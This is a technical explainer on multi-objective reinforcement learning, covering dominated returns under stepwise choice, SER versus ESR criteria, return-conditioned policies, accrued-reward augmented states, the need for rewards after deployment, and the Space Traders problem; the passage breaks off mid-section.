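# Return-conditioned policies and accrued-reward states in multi-objective agents

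## Why an agent with several objectives must hold to one overall policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. In its standard form, each action brings one reward, and the agent tries to maximize their sum. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with several, one for each thing the designer cares about. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives the example of a dam operator who has to store water for farmers downstream while keeping the lake low enough not to flood its shores.

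An agent with one objective can ignore the reward it has already earned, because that reward is the same whatever it does next. This is not true in general for an agent with several objectives. If it uses stepwise choice, comparing actions at each step without considering earlier rewards or a chosen overall policy, it can make choices that each look defensible but together do worse on every objective than some other course of action. Such an agent lacks commitment, meaning some feature that makes its later choices fit the overall policy its earlier choices relied on. One design provides commitment by giving the agent a list of totals to reach by the end, and another does so by adding a running tally of past rewards to what the agent observes.

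### Returns and dominance

The usual formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can meet), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a probability for each starting state. Its reward function returns a vector with one entry per objective. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the reward vectors along the way:

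G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In the main example below, γ is 1, so the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

Two vector returns, such as (10,0) and (5,5), can't always be ranked without knowing how much each objective matters. Some comparisons don't require that knowledge. One return Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable returns that no other achievable return dominates. When chance affects the outcome, the standard definition compares policies by their expected returns, which are averages over many episodes.

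### A game of two rounds

Suppose that in each of two rounds the agent picks one of three options, and chance plays no part:

- X pays (4,0)
- Y pays (0,4)
- Z pays (3,3)

No option dominates another within a round, because X gives the highest reward on the first objective, Y gives the highest on the second, and Z falls between them on both. The order of the rounds does not affect the sum, so there are six possible totals.

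| Choices | Total return | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|
| X and X | (8,0) | yes |
| X and Z | (7,3) | yes |
| Z and Z | (6,6) | yes |
| Y and Z | (3,7) | yes |
| Y and Y | (0,8) | yes |
| X and Y | (4,4) | no: (6,6) dominates it |

An agent that picks X and then Y never takes a dominated option, yet it ends two points short on both objectives. X is a sensible first choice for an agent aiming for (8,0) or (7,3), and Y is a sensible second choice for one aiming for (3,7) or (0,8), but no policy on the front contains both. An agent can easily make this pair of choices if it tosses a coin among undominated options or if its weights on the objectives drift between rounds.

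Longer games make a dominated total more likely. Any sequence containing both an X and a Y has a dominated total, because replacing that pair with two Zs adds 2 to each objective. All other sequences are undominated. Over two rounds, 7 of the 9 possible sequences are undominated. Over ten rounds, only 2,047 of 59,049 are, so an agent picking at random among undominated options would finish with a dominated total more than 96 per cent of the time.

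This result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. *Pareto Sums of Pareto Sets* (Funke, Hespe and colleagues, 2024) studies the sums formed by adding every member of one undominated set to every member of another. In its opening illustration, two sets of 10 points give 100 sums, of which only 27 are undominated. The paper applies this to route planning with two kinds of cost, where joining two stretches of road, each with its own list of good routes, produces many combined routes that are dominated by others.

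### Why a record of past reward is not enough

The agent could still make this mistake even if it remembered the first round. Suppose it keeps track of the accrued reward, the vector of rewards received so far in the episode. After X, it holds (4,0) and adds this to each option, so it compares (8,0), (4,4) and (7,3) instead of (4,0), (0,4) and (3,3). Still no option dominates another, so Y is still permissible.

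For any accrued reward c and any two options a and b, a dominates b exactly when c + a dominates c + b. This is because dominance compares one objective at a time, and adding the same number to both sides of a comparison cannot reverse it. Mifrani (2024), in *Efficient points in a sum of sets of alternatives*, proves a version for a much wider class of comparisons. If addition preserves the comparison, and no two different options count as equally good, then adding the same element to every option in an undominated set leaves the set undominated.

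After opening with X, the agent can no longer reach (6,6), the total that dominates (4,4). It cannot detect this loss by looking only at the options that remain. Keeping a running total of its rewards helps only if the agent also has a fixed target to compare the total with, or a fixed function that scores whole returns.

### Utility functions, and two ways to average

A utility function u maps a return vector to a single number that measures how good the return is. Suppose u rises whenever one objective improves and no other gets worse. Then a dominated return can never score highest, because any return that dominates it scores higher. An agent that maximises such a function over whole policies will therefore never choose a policy that yields (4,4) in the two-round game. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) regard this condition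 on u as very mild, because it requires only that more of an objective be better, other things equal.

Once outcomes depend on chance, the designer has to decide whether to average before or after applying u. Writing E for the average over episodes, the two criteria are:

Scalarised expected return (SER): u( E[G] )

Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[ u(G) ]

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference between SER and ESR with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, so only the average journey matters and the commuter should plan by SER. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters individually and the commuter should plan by ESR. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) likewise recommend ESR where people care about the outcome of each episode and SER where they care about the average over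 many.

The gap between SER and ESR utility can be large. Suppose u is the smaller of the two totals, which favors fairness between objectives, and the agent tosses a coin before the game to decide between playing X twice and playing Y twice. Its returns are (8,0) or (0,8) with equal probability. These average to (4,4), so its SER utility is 4, but its ESR utility is 0 because every episode leaves one objective at zero. Playing Z twice gives a utility of 6 under both criteria.

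### The two remedies at work

A return-conditioned policy takes as input both the state and a target return to reach by the end of the episode. In the two-step example, X pays (4,0), Y pays (0,4) and Z pays (3,3). If the target is (6,6), opening with X would leave (2,6) and opening with Y would leave (6,2), and no option pays either amount. Opening with Z leaves (3,3), so the agent picks Z again. If the target is (7,3), the agent can open with X, which leaves (3,3) for Z to pay, or with Z, which leaves (4,0) for X to pay. The remaining target is the original target minus the accrued reward, so it records past reward as long as the original target stays fixed. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) trains a neural network that acts on a remaining target of this kind.

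The target still has to be chosen somehow, and it has to be achievable. If the agent were asked for (8,8), no first action would leave a remainder it could reach, and the definition of a target does not specify what it should do then.

The other remedy keeps u fixed and adds the accrued reward, along with the time step where that matters, to the environment's state, forming the augmented state. Suppose again that u is the smaller total, and that the agent already holds (4,0). Adding X gives (8,0), with utility 0, adding Z gives (7,3), with utility 3, and adding Y gives (4,4), with utility 4, so Y is the best second choice. An agent that doesn't track the reward from the first round applies u to each option alone, scores X and Y at 0 and Z at 3, and picks Z.

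Once the agent holds (4,0), Y is the correct choice, even though it leads to (4,4), which (6,6) dominates. The agent can no longer reach (6,6), and among the three totals still available, (4,4) is undominated and the fairest. If the agent itself chose the opening that gave it (4,0), that choice was the mistake. An agent that looks ahead with the same u opens with Z, because Z can lead to a utility of 6, while the best it can get after X or Y is 4. If chance or another controller produced the first (4,0), the agent made no error.

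Roijers and colleagues give a similar case with the same u. The agent arrives in a state having earned either (5,0) or (3,3), and can then take either (4,4) or (0,5). After (5,0) it should take (0,5), for a total of (5,5). After (3,3) it should take (4,4), for a total of (7,7). A rule based only on the current state can't make the right choice in both cases.

This is also why the standard solution methods fail. They rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the best value that can follow. Hayes and colleagues point out that a non-linear u does not split that way. In the two-round game, an agent that has already received (4,0) can reach a utility of at most 4, but adding the utility of (4,0), which is 0, to the best utility available in the second round, which is 3, gives 3.

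Applying u to each round's reward and adding up the results does not reliably avoid these problems, even if the utility function is consistent. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls this criterion "returns of scalarised rewards" and considers it appropriate where each immediate combination of rewards matters in its own right, for instance where certain combinations are dangerous the moment they occur. In the two-round game, it leads to Z twice only by luck. It fails when the options are (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper by D. J. White. If the agent scores each round by its smaller reward, it picks (1,1) both times and collects (2,2), although alternating between the other two options would have brought (3,3). In the endless version of the game, with discounting, alternating dominates always picking (1,1) whenever γ is above 0.5. A general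 preference for the middle option would therefore not protect the agent either.

How much the agent must remember depends on the problem. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, note that a policy need not depend on accrued reward if the agent always reaches a given state with the same total. This holds when the environment is fully deterministic or when all reward comes on the last step. An agent that has settled on "Z, then Z" already knows what reward it will have accrued. Even then, methods that choose actions by comparing estimated values may need the accrued reward. In stochastic problems, accrued reward and a fixed u can still be insufficient under SER, as in a small test problem called Space Traders.

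### What linear weights avoid, and what they miss

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, and with it the whole difficulty disappears. Let w be the vector of weights and c the accrued reward. The difference in utility between options a and b is

w·(c + a) − w·(c + b) = w·a − w·b

and c has dropped out. In the two-round game, put weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second. X scores 4w, Y scores 4(1 − w) and Z always scores 3. X wins when w is above 3/4, Y when it is below 1/4, and Z in between. No single w picks X in one round and Y in the other. The agent can forget its past safely because the weights do the committing, provided nobody changes them halfway through.

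*AETDICE* (2026), a paper on learning with non-linear utilities from fixed data, notes that a linear utility u commutes with the expectation. SER and ESR then coincide, and the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the single reward w·r.

Linear weights make some good policies unreachable. The two-round game is a borderline case, because (7,3) lies exactly halfway between (8,0) and (6,6), so an agent with linear weights can reach it only at w = 3/4, where X and Z tie. If a point on the front lies below the line joining its neighbours, in what the literature calls a concave part of the front, no weights select it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a one-step example with three undominated actions, whose rewards are (1,0), (0.5,0.5) and (0.65,0.3). The third action beats the second only if the weight on the first objective exceeds about 0.57, and it beats the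 first only if that weight is below about 0.46. Yet someone may well want such a compromise. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, to keep both sets of clients partly satisfied, although the site yields too little in total to be the best choice at any pair of prices.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the loss from linear weighting on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the steps needed to fetch it. Their version has a concave Pareto front of ten points. Agents trained with 11 settings of linear weights found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps sets of undominated returns instead of reducing them to a single number, found nine. Hypervolume, the usual summary score, is the volume of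 return space that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. It was 777.66 for the two extremes and 801.84 for the full front, so the linear agents achieved 97 per cent of the full front's score with only a fifth of its solutions.

A non-linear function does not automatically fix this. Shah and Jeewa also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an action by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and found three of the ten. Their formula applies the function to each action's estimated future return and omits the accrued reward, which may partly explain the poor result.

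Choosing between policies at random partly solves this problem. Roijers and colleagues show that an agent that draws one of several policies at the start of each episode can achieve, on average, any point on the line between their returns. In the one-step example, choosing (1,0) with probability 0.3 and (0.5,0.5) otherwise averages (0.65,0.35), which dominates (0.65,0.3), the action that linear weights could not find. That is enough under SER, but it may not be under ESR, because each episode still returns either (1,0) or (0.5,0.5). Only (0.65,0.3) works for a user who needs at least 0.6 on the first objective and 0.25 on the second in every episode.

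## A two-step fairness problem: putting accrued reward into the state

In the two-round game, the agent chose both of its rewards. Vamplew and Foale study a similar problem in which chance alone decides the first. That reward is (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability. Either way, the agent reaches the same state, where it chooses between rewards of (4,0) and (0,4), and the episode ends. The utility function u is again the smaller of the two totals, and γ is 1.

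An agent that remembers the first reward takes the opposite one. It finishes every episode with (4,4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state has to pick blindly. If it happens to repeat the first reward, it ends with (8,0) or (0,8) and a utility of 0. Randomising does not help. If the agent takes (4,0) with probability p, its average utility is

½ × 4(1 − p) + ½ × 4p = 2

whatever the value of p.

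These figures use ESR. Under SER, an agent without memory could also reach 4 by tossing a fair coin at the second step, although half of its episodes would leave one objective at zero. The agent needs some memory for every episode to be fair.

### Why the running total is enough

Under ESR, the agent needs only the current state, the accrued reward and the time. It could store its full history instead, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

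To see why, split the return at time t. Let c be the accrued reward, with each past reward discounted back to the start of the episode, and let F be the sum of the rewards still to come, discounted back to time t. The whole return is then c + γᵗF, and the agent should follow whichever plan maximises

E[ u(c + γᵗF) ]

given its history so far. *AETDICE* writes the ESR objective in this split form, without the discount.

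The history affects this quantity only through the state, c and t. The time t determines the discount γᵗ and the number of steps left. The current state determines the probability of each F under a given plan, because in a Markov decision process the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action. If two histories agree on the state, c and t, then the same plans are available after both, and each plan leads to each final utility with the same probability. A plan that is best after one history is therefore best after the other.

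Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, turn this into a recursion that replaces the Bellman equation. With T steps in the episode and n of them remaining, the best achievable value V satisfies

V(s, c, 0) = u(c)

V(s, c, n) = maxₐ E[ V(s′, c + γᵀ⁻ⁿ r(s,a), n − 1) ]

where s′ is the next state. The function u enters only once, when no steps remain. What passes backward from there is a single number, the expected utility of playing on as well as possible. In the fairness problem, an agent that holds (4,0) with one step left can reach u(8,0) = 0 or u(4,4) = 4, so its position is worth 4. The position with (0,4) is also worth 4, and so is the start.

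Peng and colleagues assume that the state and action together determine the reward, so only the next state is random. In the fairness problem the reward is also random, so the average must also be taken over rewards, but the argument is otherwise the same.

The result is older than its multi-objective form. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder prove it for a single running cost, where a non-linear u expresses an attitude to risk. They trace the idea of summarising the past this way to papers Kreps published in 1977.

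All of this assumes ESR. Under SER, how good an action is also depends on what the agent would do in episodes with different random outcomes, and no record of the current episode contains that information.

### Battery gauges and augmented states

The term "augmented state" goes back at least to Geibel's 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, which calls one of its methods AugMDP. Geibel's agent should earn as much reward as possible, and the cost of a single run may exceed a limit only with a small permitted probability. The example is a robot that collects items and must not run out of battery. As in ESR, the limit applies to each run separately, so saving energy in one run can't make up for a flat battery in another.

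Geibel did not present the basic idea as new, and called it "RL folklore" to include the battery's status in the state. AugMDP generalises this to any accumulating cost. It cuts the range of possible costs into intervals of equal length, so that the number of states stays finite. A robot in state x that has accrued cost C by time t, and takes an action costing k, moves to

(x′, the interval containing C + γᵗk, t + 1)

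The agent then learns in the usual way from the ordinary reward, plus a penalty whenever the accrued cost exceeds the limit. A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious. This method works for a ceiling on cost but not for a floor under profit. Every run begins with zero profit, so the agent would already be below the floor and would be penalized from the start.

Geibel compared AugMDP with three other methods on randomly generated problems of 2 to 50 states, and it came last. Linear programming did best, and a weighted sum of reward and cost, which doesn't track accrued cost, did about as well. Geibel attributed AugMDP's poor result to its much larger state space and to errors from rounding costs into intervals. A policy that can react to the accrued cost is at least as good in principle as one that can't, but the agent has to learn it from experience, and AugMDP spread that experience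 over many more states.

### Q-learning with an augmented state

Q-learning is a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of estimates. For each state and action, the table holds the reward that the agent expects from then on, and the agent corrects it after every step. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out a version for several objectives. Each table entry Q is a vector, and each row belongs to an augmented state. An episode runs like this:

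1. Set the accrued reward P to zero on every objective, and clear the list of recent steps that are due for correction.
2. Observe the first state s₀ and form the augmented state (s₀, P, γ⁰). Choose an action by applying u to the Q vectors, with an occasional random choice for exploration.
3. Take the action and observe the reward Rₜ and the next state.
4. Add the discounted reward to the tally: P ← P + γᵗRₜ.
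5. Form the next augmented state, (sₜ₊₁, P, γᵗ⁺¹).
6. For every action available there, estimate the return of the whole episode: V = P + γᵗ⁺¹Q.
7. Apply u to each V. The action with the highest score is the greedy action a*. The action that the agent will really take next, a′, is either a* or an exploratory choice.
8. Compute the error in the last estimate: δ = Rₜ + γQ(next augmented state, a*) − Q(last augmented state, last action).
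9. Shift the last estimate by a fraction of δ, and shift the estimates for earlier steps by smaller fractions. If a′ differs from a*, clear the list of earlier steps, because what follows will no longer reflect the greedy policy.
10. Take a′ and continue from line 3.

The table holds only future reward, so line 6 adds the past reward, P, before applying u. In the fairness problem, suppose the first step gave (4,0). The table lists (4,0) and (0,4) for the two options. Adding P gives (8,0) and (4,4), which score 0 and 4, so the agent takes the option that gives (0,4).

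The tally also complicates the use of shaping rewards, the small bonuses designers often add to steer an inexperienced agent toward useful behaviour. With a single objective, designers add the bonus to the reward. Here the bonus would enter P, so u would score a total that includes points the user does not care about. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the shaping reward may have to become a separate objective.

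### Why discounting puts the clock in the state

Line 6 multiplies future reward by γᵗ⁺¹, so the agent's choice can depend on the time even when the state and accrued reward are the same. Suppose γ = 0.5 and u is still the smaller total. Two routes lead to the same state. One takes a single step and gives a reward of (1,0). The other takes two steps, giving (1,0) on the first and nothing on the second. The agent arrives with an accrued reward of (1,0) either way, then chooses between a final reward of (0,4) and one of (4,3).

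| Steps taken so far | Discount | Total after (0,4) | Total after (4,3) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1,2), utility 1 | (3,1.5), utility 1.5 | (4,3) |
| 2 | 0.25 | (1,1), utility 1 | (2,0.75), utility 0.75 | (0,4) |

If the state omitted the time, the agent would have to make the same choice in both rows. Its estimates might also never converge, because the correct estimate for what looks like one state would keep changing.

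In an appendix to the full version of their paper, Peng and colleagues argue that the loss from omitting the time can be as large as one likes. Their agent has accrued (0,D) and chooses between (ε,R) and (2ε,0), with utility equal to the first total plus the square of the second. Writing g for the current discount, the first option is better by

g(2DR − ε + gR²)

If D is slightly less than ε/2R, the first two terms almost cancel and leave a small negative number, so the sign depends on g. The example shows that the agent needs the clock, but not that the loss is unlimited, because an agent that always takes (ε,R) gets gε + (D + gR)², which is at least half of the 2gε + D² that the other option gives.

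The *Issues* paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had previously identified the need for the time step in multi-objective Q-learning. However, Geibel's augmented state already included the elapsed time whenever γ was below 1, and AugMDP used Q-learning with two criteria. Bäuerle and Rieder also add the current discount factor to the state. The choice between storing t and γᵗ is a practical one. Vamplew and colleagues prefer γᵗ because it always lies between 0 and 1, while t can grow without limit.

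When γ equals 1, the state can omit the time step unless the episode ends after a fixed number of steps. In that case, the state may need to include the time remaining even for an agent with a single objective.

### Past luck and future luck

The exact recursion passes back an expected utility, whereas the algorithm's table passes back an average vector, and the agent applies u to that average. Under ESR, the agent therefore accounts correctly for random outcomes that have already occurred, but not for those still to come.

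Vamplew and colleagues show this with a single choice between two actions that give rewards on three objectives. Rewards on the second and third objectives are always negative, and the utility is twice the first total minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7,−1,−5) or (7,−5,−1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. The other action always gives (8,−3,−3), for a utility of 16 − 9 = 7. The first action is better under ESR, but its table entry converges to the average, (7,−3,−3), whose utility is only 5, so the agent picks the second action.

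They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes at each of many settings. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended on the wrong action. Only very high learning rates worked, probably because the estimate then stays close to the latest outcome instead of the average. The accrued reward doesn't help here because it is zero when the agent makes its only choice.

The same fault can occur in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent can enter a branch where two further actions give rewards of (7,−1,−5) and (7,−5,−1). Both are worth 9, and Q-learning agents normally break ties at random. The estimated value of entering the branch then drifts toward their average, (7,−3,−3), and the agent prefers another branch worth 7. This happens because the estimate for the first action depends on a later choice that is not yet fixed. When Vamplew and colleagues made the agent always break ties in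 favour of the lower-numbered action, the number of trials that ended on the worse policy fell by 1,493, almost 30 per cent of all trials. Some settings still failed, probably because the agent's choice of the best later action changed during learning.

A linear u would prevent all of this, because the average of two equally good vectors would be as good as either one. For other utility functions, a designer can follow the recursion more closely and store expected utilities, for instance by defining a scalar reward on the augmented state.

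### When the agent can do without the tally

The accrued reward cancels out under a linear u, and Bäuerle and Rieder identify a non-linear case where it does so too. Take one objective and let u(x) = −e^(−kx), a standard way to model aversion to risk. Then

u(c + F) = e^(−kc) × u(F)

The factor e^(−kc) is positive and the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. Bäuerle and Rieder illustrate this with a gambler who plays independent games at fixed odds. If she has this utility and can borrow, she stakes the same amount each time no matter how much she has won or lost. With discounting, c still drops out, but the discount factor has to stay in the state.

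This could extend to several objectives if u is the exponential of a weighted sum. But such a function ranks deterministic outcomes exactly as the weighted sum does, so it misses the same compromises and can't express a preference for the smaller total.

Adding the tally is also unnecessary when the state already contains it. If the gambler's utility is a power of her final capital, her best stake is a fixed fraction of her current capital, which the game has to track anyway. Similarly, the battery gauge in Geibel's example already gives the robot the tally it needs.

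Vamplew and Foale's exemption for deterministic environments holds only if the agent never reaches the same state with different reward totals. Peng and colleagues describe a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. A ride in A gives a reward of (1,0), a ride in B gives (0,1), and driving between them takes a step and gives no reward. The undominated totals are (3,0), (1,1) and (0,2). To get (1,1), the taxi serves A once, drives to B and serves B once. It therefore has to take two different actions in A, even though the environment is deterministic.

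A taxi that sees only its location and follows a deterministic rule either stays in A for good or leaves at once. If it instead decides whether to stay or leave A by tossing a fair coin each time, and always takes a ride in B, it reaches (1,1) in a quarter of its episodes, and no other probability of staying gives a higher rate. Adding either the accrued reward or the time to the state would solve the problem, because with a fixed start and a fixed plan, the time determines what the taxi has earned.

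### The reward signal after deployment

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent needs rewards only while it learns. Once training ends, its developers can fix the policy, which then needs only the current state. A policy over augmented states also takes the accrued reward as an input, so somebody has to keep supplying rewards for as long as the agent runs, even if it never learns again. Vamplew and Foale observe that nobody had reported this consequence before, although such states were already widely used.

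If the developers switch off the rewards after training, the agent reaches the second step of the fairness problem with a tally of (0,0), which it never had at that step during training. Whichever of the two options it takes, it averages 2, the same as an agent without a memory. A return-conditioned policy has the same weakness if it subtracts each reward from its target, because without rewards it can't work out how much of the target remains.

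A natural substitute is a reward model, a program that learns during training to predict the reward from the state and the action. But the usual training method makes it predict the average reward. In the first step of the fairness problem, it predicts (2,2), the average of (4,0) and (0,4), in every episode. A better model of the same kind would not help, because the state and action contain no information about which reward the agent received.

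Vamplew and Foale extend the problem to show the effect, with a third option that pays (3,3) for certain. An agent with access to the true rewards has no use for it, because balancing the first reward gives a higher utility, as in the two-round game. Once the reward model takes over, the ranking changes:

| Option at the second step | Total according to the model | Actual totals | Average utility (ESR) | Utility of the average (SER) |
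|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | (6,2) | (8,0) or (4,4) | 2 | 2 |
| (0,4) | (2,6) | (4,4) or (0,8) | 2 | 2 |
| (3,3) | (5,5) | (7,3) or (3,7) | 3 | 5 |

The trained policy chose only the options that give (4,0) and (0,4), and without the true rewards, either option gives an average utility of 2. The best policy is now to take (3,3) every time, which gives a utility of 3. Switching to a reward model has changed which policy is best, so a policy that was optimal in training can be the wrong one to deploy.

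### Training on the reward model from the start

Vamplew and Foale propose letting the agent use the reward model from the start of training, so that its accrued reward means the same thing before and after deployment. In the extended problem, the agent would see an accrued reward of (2,2) at the second step of every episode and could learn to respond by choosing (3,3).

How well this works depends on the criterion. SER concerns averages, so a model that predicts average rewards loses nothing in this example. The model's total of (5,5) is the average return, and its utility of 5 is the highest that any policy can reach under SER, with or without access to the true rewards. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses a Q-learning method for SER that is designed this way. Alongside the main table, the agent learns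 to estimate the immediate reward for each state and action, and it adds these estimates to its tally instead of the rewards it received. After deployment, such an agent could continue its tally from its own estimates, but Space Traders shows that this does not make it reliable under SER.

Under ESR the loss is permanent. The agent gets a utility of 3 instead of 4 because it no longer has the information it needs to get 4. It can also misjudge its options. Suppose the certain option gave a reward of (1.5,1.5) instead of (3,3). The model would predict a total of (3.5,3.5), which looks better than the utility of 2 available elsewhere. The true total would be (5.5,1.5) or (1.5,5.5), with a utility of only 1.5. To avoid this mistake, the agent should take the model's tally as input during training but learn from the utility of the true returns, which are still available then.

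Peng and colleagues assume that the state and action determine the reward. Under this assumption, an accurate model reproduces the true accrued reward, even if transitions between states are random. If the reward itself is random, they note that learning its average is enough for a linear u but not for a non-linear one.

A reward model may also run consistently high or low. The resulting error in the tally adds the same amount to every option in line 6 of the algorithm. Vamplew and colleagues tested what happens when every option's estimated return is too high by the same amount, though they did not study faulty tallies. They used ten routes from a version of Deep Sea Treasure, with 1,000 random settings of each utility function. Linear utilities were unaffected. A utility with a hard threshold, which maximises treasure as long as the trip stays within a time limit, produced many wrong choices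 after even a slight overestimate, and almost every choice was wrong once the overestimate was large enough. In one case with a limit of 13 steps, an overestimate of 2.5 moved a 14-step trip from eighth place to first. A reward model that undercounted the time already spent would cause the same kind of error.

### Which applications need to worry

The requirement is easy to meet when the deployed machine can count its own rewards. A robot can read its battery and count its steps, and a taxi can count its rides. It is harder to meet when the reward was available only in training. A simulator can compute rewards from quantities that no sensor records in the real world. People may rate an agent's behaviour step by step in the laboratory, but they are unlikely to keep rating every action once the product is in use. Rewards can also arrive too late, as when a medical test result that comes after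 treatment has ended can help train the next policy but cannot guide the current one.

Measurement has to continue in the work-schedule example from *It's a matter of timescale*. A company assigns three employees to three tasks every day for 30 days, and each task exposes the person doing it to a toxic substance. The dose depends on the task, the employee's skill and chance. Harm depends non-linearly on each person's total dose over the month, and utility falls most steeply around a total of 400. The most skilled employee would receive about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, or roughly 525 over the month, so the company has to rotate people according to the dose each has already absorbed.

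If every employee wears a dosimeter, the scheduler can move someone who has had several high-dose days to lighter work. If it used a reward model that predicts average doses instead, it would record about 17.5 for her on each of those days and not move her.

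## Space Traders: a problem that accrued reward does not solve

In the fairness problem, the agent could respond to its luck because its accrued reward reflected it. In Space Traders, the luck that matters occurs in other episodes, so the reward accrued in the current episode cannot reflect it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used this problem to show that Q-learning can miss the best policy under SER and settle on a Pareto-dominated one, even though the agent has a fixed utility function and tracks its accrued reward.

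### The delivery problem

A trader starts on planet A, takes a shipment to planet B and returns to A with the payment. On each leg it chooses one of three ways to travel, and a failed leg ends the episode. The reward has two parts, success and time. The success reward is 1 if the trader gets home with the payment and 0 otherwise. The time reward is negative, and becomes more negative the longer the journey takes.

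| Leg | Action | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | Indirect | 1.0 | (0,−12) | none | (0,−12) |
| From A | Direct | 0.9 | (0,−6) | (0,−1) | (0,−5.5) |
| From A | Teleport | 0.85 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| From B | Indirect | 1.0 | (1,−10) | none | (1,−10) |
| From B | Direct | 0.9 | (1,−8) | (0,−7) | (0.9,−7.9) |
| From B | Teleport | 0.85 | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0.85,0) |

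Three actions in each of two states make nine deterministic policies. Their names here are pairs of initials, so DI means Direct from A and Indirect from B. The mean return of a policy is the mean reward of its first leg, plus the chance of reaching B times the mean reward of its second leg. For DI, this is

(0,−5.5) + 0.9 × (1,−10) = (0.9,−14.5)

| Policy | Mean return | Succeeds at least 88% of the time? | Dominated by |
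|---|---|---|---|
| II | (1,−22) | yes | none |
| ID | (0.9,−19.9) | yes | DI |
| IT | (0.85,−12) | no | TI |
| DI | (0.9,−14.5) | yes | none |
| DD | (0.81,−12.61) | no | TI |
| DT | (0.765,−5.5) | no | none |
| TI | (0.85,−8.5) | no | none |
| TD | (0.765,−6.715) | no | DT |
| TT | (0.7225,0) | no | none |

The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88 per cent of the time. This kind of utility is known as thresholded lexicographic ordering. It makes sense here only under SER, because a single trip either succeeds or fails, so only an average over many trips can be compared with 88 per cent. Three policies meet the threshold, and DI is the fastest of them.

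Linear weights would never select DI, because it lies below the line joining TI and II. A trader that chose randomly between TI and II before each trip could therefore beat DI on both objectives, but the experiments below allow only deterministic policies because some applications require them.

### Why the agent settles on a dominated policy

The agent uses the version of Q-learning designed for SER, which keeps a running total of estimated rewards. Its decisions are easiest to follow backwards, starting from planet B.

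Success is rewarded only on the last leg, so the accrued success reward at B is zero whichever way the trader came. Adding it leaves the success rates unchanged, at 1 for Indirect, 0.9 for Direct and 0.85 for Teleport. Teleport misses the threshold. Indirect and Direct both meet it, and Direct is faster by 2.1 on average. The accrued time reward adds the same amount to all three actions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The agent therefore always returns by Direct.

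With that choice fixed, the agent at A compares ID, DD and TD, which succeed 90, 81 and 76.5 per cent of the time. Only ID meets the threshold, so the agent chooses it, with a mean return of (0.9, −19.9). But DI succeeds equally often and is faster by 5.4.

The mistake is easier to see over 1,000 trips, of which 880 must succeed. If the trader leaves by Indirect, all 1,000 trips reach B, and returning by Direct brings 900 home. If it leaves by Direct, only 900 reach B, and returning by Direct brings 810 home, which is too few. To bring 880 home, the return leg must succeed about 97.8 per cent of the time (880/900), which only Indirect can do. If the trader leaves by Teleport, only 850 trips reach B, so no return action can meet the target. The right action at B therefore depends on how many trips fail before reaching it.

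More memory would not help by itself. The time part of the tally is −12, −5.5 or 0 at B, depending on the first action, so the augmented state already distinguishes the three routes. DI doesn't need that information, since it amounts to "Direct from A, Indirect from B". The problem is that the agent chooses by applying u to the average return of trips that have reached B, whereas SER applies u to the average over all trips. According to *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati described the same difficulty for planning algorithms in 2007.

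Ding, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley tested several ways around the problem in that paper, which was published in final form in 2025. They trained each agent 20 times, for 20,000 episodes per run, and counted how often the final policy was the best one. They did this first with a constant learning rate of 0.01, at which each update corrects 1 per cent of the error in an estimate, and then with a rate that fell steadily to zero.

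With the constant rate, the unmodified agent ended on ID in 13 runs, II in four, IT in two and DI in one. With the decaying rate, it ended on ID in all 20. Better estimates made the agent more consistent, but it chose the wrong policy in every run.

### Putting failures into the reward

A designer can't change the odds of a space flight but can change the rewards. Ding and colleagues gave the trader −1 for success whenever a leg failed, instead of 0. A policy that succeeds 88 per cent of the time now averages

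0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76

so 0.76 became the new threshold. The mean success reward for leaving A is now 0 for Indirect, −0.1 for Direct and −0.15 for Teleport. From B, it is 1, 0.8 and 0.7.

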